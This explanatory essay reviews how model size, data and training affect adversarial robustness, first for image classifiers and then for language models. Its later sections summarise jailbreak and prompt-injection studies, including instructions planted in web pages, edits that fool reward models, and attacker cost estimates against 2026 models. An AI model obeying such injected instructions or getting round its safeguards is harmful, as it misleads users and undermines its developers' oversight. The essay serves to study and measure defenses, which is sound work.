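Comparisons between published networks can be misleading because teams change several things at once. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 under one system. They varied the size from 36 million to 266 million parameters, along with the training loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. Some networks were also trained on a million synthetic images.

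Debenedetti and colleagues took the most robust network at each level of computation and fitted a curve to the results. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%. They concluded that computation helps adversarial training much less than it helps ordinary training.

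They also found that model size mattered more when the training data included synthetic images. The choice of loss and whether training averaged the parameters over time made a large difference without those images, but mattered less with them.

One of their results is a reason for caution about small differences between published scores. When they followed a published recipe for a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, they got a robust accuracy of 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. That gap of 3.7 points is larger than the usual gain from making a model seven times larger.

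The curve was also no limit on what other methods could achieve. Within a year, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using far more synthetic data of higher quality. They carried out 238 training runs with eight WideResNets, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They used seven sets of images of different quality, and networks normally saw each image only once. For the best images, they described the loss under attack as

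loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces only the first term. Even an infinitely large one would still have a loss of B/D^β + E, so size alone cannot make up for a shortage of data.

For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best balance between network size and data. If computation grows tenfold, the network should become about 3 times larger and the number of images should grow about 3.3 times. The law of robustness also requires size to grow in proportion to the number of images, since its threshold is nd, but it requires far more parameters per image. The best network had about 365 million parameters, judging by how the count grows with depth, and saw 300 million distinct synthetic images. That is about 1.2 parameters per image,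 while the law would require 40 even with an effective dimension of 40.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the earlier record network, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation. Its slightly better synthetic training images may account for part of the gain, but among the networks the team compared at this budget, robust accuracy fell as size increased.

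The formula's constant E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, corresponds to the ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The team judged that 727 of them no longer matched their labels, and more parameters can't correct errors of this kind. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

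### The current records

Sources disagree on the highest robust accuracy achieved on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network at 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues' tables list the same modified network at 73.10%, below the original. A larger transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% but does not appear in Croce and colleagues' tables. The best robust accuracy is therefore about 74% or 75%. None of the leaderboard entries that Bunzel surveyed in July 2026 is from after 2024.

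| Dataset | Radius | Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | About 365 million | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 86.06% |
| ImageNet-1K | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | Swin-L | About 200 million | 59.68% |
| ImageNet-1K | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | ViT-g/14 | About 1 billion | 71.0% |

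The last network in the table comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It appears to be the largest adversarially trained image classifier with published scores. It is not in the leaderboard tables of Croce and colleagues, where the best ImageNet entry is Swin-L.

### What larger networks gained on ImageNet

The ImageNet entries of Croce and colleagues include four versions of a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, all from one team and with the same basic design.

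| Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 29 million | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| About 50 million | 74.10% | 52.42% |
| About 89 million | 75.90% | 56.14% |
| About 198 million | 77.00% | 57.70% |

Increasing the number of parameters sevenfold raised robust accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, more than twice the usual gain on CIFAR-10. As on CIFAR-10, error rates fell by similar proportions with and without an attack, here about 16%.

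Wang and colleagues then scaled up both the network and the data. They first trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion images from the web. Adversarial training has to construct an attack on every training image, so with ten attack steps it takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by using only two or three attack steps and by shrinking the images to 84 by 84 pixels for most of the training. The network saw 5.12 billion of these small images, followed by about 45 million larger ones from ImageNet-1K.

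Wang and colleagues report that the result beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points. Most of this gain probably did not come from size. They trained a smaller transformer, with about 630 million parameters, on the same data, and it reached 69.8%, only 1.2 points below the network with 1 billion parameters. Both networks classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly.

Some evidence that larger vision models are more robust comes from tests without a worst-case attacker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained in different ways on datasets ranging from ImageNet-1K to billions of images. One of its tests, ImageNet-C, applies effects such as blur and fog, which don't depend on the model. Accuracy on such tests is a poor guide to performance on adversarial examples. In the tables of Croce and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50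 classifies 39.48% of ImageNet images correctly under common corruptions, but none under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 73.46% under corruptions and zero under an attack of radius 8/255. A link between model size and accuracy on corrupted images therefore can't test the law's prediction.

### Have any networks reached the threshold?

For CIFAR-10, the answer depends on which images count as training examples. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The table compares nd with the size of the networks, first counting every number as a dimension and then using an effective dimension of 40, the estimate for ImageNet. The effective dimension of CIFAR-10 may be lower.

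| Distinct training images | nd for d = 3,072 | nd for d = 40 | Network size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 154 million | 2 million | 267 million | 57.14% |
| 50 million synthetic | 154 billion | 2 billion | 302 million | 74.97% |
| 300 million synthetic | 922 billion | 12 billion | About 365 million | 73.71% |

The network in the first row is above the threshold even if every pixel value counts, yet it is the least robust of the three. The other two are far below the threshold on either assumption. If reaching nd parameters made networks robust, we would expect the reverse order.

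This is consistent with the law, which does not guarantee that a model with more than nd parameters will be robust. But the comparison counts against the explanation implied by the forecast, that models lack robustness because they have too few parameters.

The ImageNet forecast of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters remains untested because nobody has published an adversarially trained image classifier of that size. The largest published one is at least ten times smaller. Bubeck and Sellke also didn't say what robust accuracy would make a model "good". Robust accuracy of 71% at a radius of 4/255 is a large improvement on the results available in 2021, but it still leaves more than a quarter of the images vulnerable or misclassified.

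With the lower estimate of the dimension, d = 40, the threshold nd for ImageNet-1K is 51 million parameters, which networks passed long ago. The ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters exceeds it but reaches only 56.14% robust accuracy. If the web images count as well, the threshold for the largest network rises to more than 40 billion parameters. That network has about five times as many parameters as earlier record holders, but its training set is about a hundred times larger than even the full ImageNet, so it is further below the threshold than they were, yet much more robust.

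### Was size the limit?

Extra data made a network of fixed size much more robust on CIFAR-10, which suggests that size was not the main obstacle. Wu, Song and colleagues kept the amount of training the same for their 85-million-parameter transformer and changed only the share of synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images. These scores are for a single 40-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, but the 17-point difference is several times the effect of size in any of the CIFAR-10 comparisons.

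Prach and Lampert looked for a lack of capacity more directly, using networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 so that their robustness can be proved. Earlier researchers had suspected that such networks were too limited to fit the data robustly. Prach and Lampert trained two of them on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes, without the usual random changes to the images, and both fitted the training images robustly. One provably classified almost all of them correctly under any change of length up to 1. Both did much worse on new images, whatever the maximum length of the change. The networks had enough parameters to fit the training set smoothly, but failed because the fit did not carry over to new images.

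In the other experiments, each doubling of the training set raised the share of new images guaranteed to be classified correctly under any change of ℓ2 size up to 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation with the same data helped much less, and the gains diminished.

Prach and Lampert's analysis of the CIFAR-10 images suggests why robust learning needs so much data. They split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The first 16 directions hold about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only those classifies about 43% of new images correctly. The directions after the first 512 hold about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only those classifies about 85% correctly. Ordinary classifiers therefore get much of their information from small details that an attacker can easily overwrite.

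They then built a dataset that left out directions 17 through 512. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on new images, but a robust one reached only 35%. This also complicates the idea of an effective dimension, because counting only the directions in which images vary most would leave out many that ordinary classifiers rely on.

These results show that network size was not the main limit for the datasets and networks in use, but it could become one. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once training sets grow by several orders of magnitude, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that size mattered more when synthetic images were available. The 302-million-parameter transformer also gained 2.8 points from longer training, which suggests that large networks need more training to benefit from their size.

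The law may also not apply to the best CIFAR-10 networks because they don't fit the noise in their labels. Fitting noise usually takes many passes over the same data, but one of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks was trained only on synthetic images, each used once. It had little chance to memorise wrong labels, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, higher than the previous record.

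## Does the law explain why large language models can still be attacked?

Bubeck and Sellke forecast that robust ImageNet classifiers would need up to 100 billion parameters, but language models reached that size first. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Users can still write inputs that make models of this size break their rules. Outsiders can also hide instructions in a web page or document that a model reads for someone else, an attack called prompt injection.

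The law sets only a minimum model size, so attacks on large language models don't count against it. But it explains those attacks poorly, because language models don't meet most of its conditions.

### Why language models are not a direct test

Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no text lies halfway between two tokens. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, so it has a Lipschitz constant with respect to those numbers, but a user can only switch between the lists that correspond to tokens. A good model also has to react sharply to some small changes. Adding the single token "not" to an instruction can reverse the right answer.

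An attack on an image classifier starts from a given picture and stays within the perturbation radius. Attackers can often send a language model any text, of any length, so there may be no original input to stay close to. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that this also limits adversarial training, because developers cannot anticipate every change an attacker might make.

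The law also applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level. In next-token prediction the noise is large, because most sentences can continue in many ways. But large models see most of their training text only once, so the loss they record on it is the loss on new text, which on average cannot be below the noise level. The finished model may fit the texts it has seen slightly better than new ones, especially passages that occur many times, but the law's bound is proportional to that improvement and so is also small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the version of the law for cross-entropy loss further divides the bound by 50,000.

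### Parameters per training example

The law's threshold is nd, which rises with the amount of training text, and that amount has grown along with the models. So even if the law applied to language models, 100 billion parameters would not be a meaningful threshold for them.

Pythia is a family of language models with public training data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model has about 12 billion parameters, was trained on about 300 billion tokens and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time. If each predicted token is an example, the model has 0.04 parameters per example. But neighbouring predictions share almost all their preceding text, so they are far from independent. Counting each window of 2,048 tokens as one example instead gives 82 parameters per example.

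The dimension is just as uncertain. The table uses 40, the estimate for ImageNet, and 2,048, which allows one dimension per token.

| What counts as an example | Number of examples | Parameters per example | nd for d = 40 | nd for d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted token | 300 billion | 0.04 | 12 trillion | 614 trillion |
| One window of 2,048 tokens | 146 million | 82 | 5.9 billion | 300 billion |

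The model exceeds the threshold in only one of the four cases. If each token's list had 5,000 numbers and every number counted as a dimension, d would be about 10 million and the model would fall short of the threshold by a factor of at least 100,000.

Larger models are not necessarily closer to the threshold. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters, but its developers used 18 trillion tokens of training data. If they trained it on all of those tokens, it has about 0.004 parameters per token, a tenth of Pythia's ratio.

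### Size alone has a weak effect

Howe and colleagues measured how the robustness of language models changes with size. They turned ten Pythia models and several Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, training each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded on unaltered text for the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers.

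| Task | What the model decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
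| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. The team ran three automated attacks that leave the correct answer unchanged: a random baseline and two stronger methods, one of which needs access to the model's internals. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as a lack of robustness.

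Larger models were sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the WordLength task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers seemed more robust on film reviews and the Harmless task, but not on spam.

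The chat models became steadily harder to attack as they grew. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which those models had received and the classifiers had not.

These classifiers are somewhat closer to the law's setting than the original language models, because they are trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. With 20,000 examples and an effective dimension of 40, the threshold nd is 800,000 parameters, and every classifier has more than that. Even at 1,000 dimensions, the threshold would be 20 million parameters, well below the size of either spam classifier above. A shortage of parameters relative to the labelled data therefore cannot explain why the larger spam classifier was easier to attack.

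### Adversarial training and the cost of an attack

Adversarial training had a much larger effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the success rate fell below 5% for classifiers of every size, and their accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

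Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round took more computation, and the larger classifiers needed more computation overall. They kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After a modest change to the attack, the larger Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness, while on some tasks the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. After a bigger change, no classifier was reliably robust.

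For each spam classifier, Howe and colleagues then estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount grows with the computation used for adversarial training. In every case, doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the defender had to scale up faster than the attacker to hold the success rate at 2%. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times more would force the attacker to use only 10 times more.

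The comparison also shows a trend that favours the defender, as larger classifiers take more computation to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. However, this extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters and one main attack. The two amounts of computation are also not directly comparable, because the defender trains once to protect every input, while the attacker must run a new attack for each one.

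### Larger reward models are not consistently harder to attack

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three reward models trained on the same 26 million comparisons between answers. As far as the researchers knew, none had undergone adversarial training.

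In the first three columns of results, an attack succeeds if edits to a bad answer make it outscore a good one. In the last column, it succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence raises a good answer's score.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Word swaps | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
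| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to attack with edits, while attacks that added sentences succeeded more often on larger models. Parameters per comparison grow from about 38 to about 308 across the three models, with no matching gain in robustness. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they started from different language models, so size isn't the only difference between them.

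Training made a clearer difference. When Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model against simple edits, the edits' success rate fell from 93.3% to 29.7% at the strongest setting.

They also showed that a weak test can exaggerate robustness. Against an adversarially trained search model, a limited attack succeeded 9% of the time, but a more thorough version succeeded 78% of the time.

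### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers can let them reason for longer, which takes more computation but no extra parameters. The law therefore doesn't predict that longer reasoning will make them more robust.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In some tasks, an attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In others, the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. By contrast, the researchers say that making models larger without adversarial training has brought little or no robustness.

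Longer reasoning did not reliably help the model resist requests for harmful information. An automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task, since the same information can have harmless and harmful uses, and people often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules.

They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without telling them which level they faced. The middle column shows, for each level, how often attacks that had worked at another level also worked there.

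| Reasoning level | Success of attacks from other levels | Average attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The most reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

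Longer reasoning can be a disadvantage if the attacker can read it. If each token of reasoning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. In one of the open models that Wu and colleagues tested, the share of reasoning texts free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range of lengths.

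Reasoning also depends on the model understanding the altered input. When attackers perturbed images shown to a version of o1, longer reasoning lowered their success rate only from 46% to 39% before levelling off. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that extra computation at answer time helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust. In their tests on a reasoning model that reads images, longer reasoning helped little at first, but much more after they adversarially trained the part that processes the image.

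Studies from 2026 also find partial protection. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine leading reasoning models. Most resisted pressure over several rounds of conversation better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured how often an open OpenAI model responded safely when it had to infer a request's harmful purpose from a long text. The rate was 27.0% with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but brought a smaller gain.

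Some newer models compress their reasoning into a few lists of numbers instead of writing it out. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that compressed reasoning does not automatically keep the robustness benefit of written reasoning, because writing out the steps gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake.

### Leading models in late 2026

The robustness of leading models varies widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated in July how much an attacker would have to spend to make four of them reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

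Such tests cover more than the language model. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse some requests, and also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse and later checks for abuse. The law describes a single function, whereas a system with these added defenses can resist attacks that would succeed against its language model alone.

The language models themselves have also improved. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new safety training techniques.

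Prompt injection remains a problem for models that read outside content. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks but 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside content. If the second score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

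*FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's test of models on realistic office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models are not always more robust. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, although extra safety instructions improved the results.
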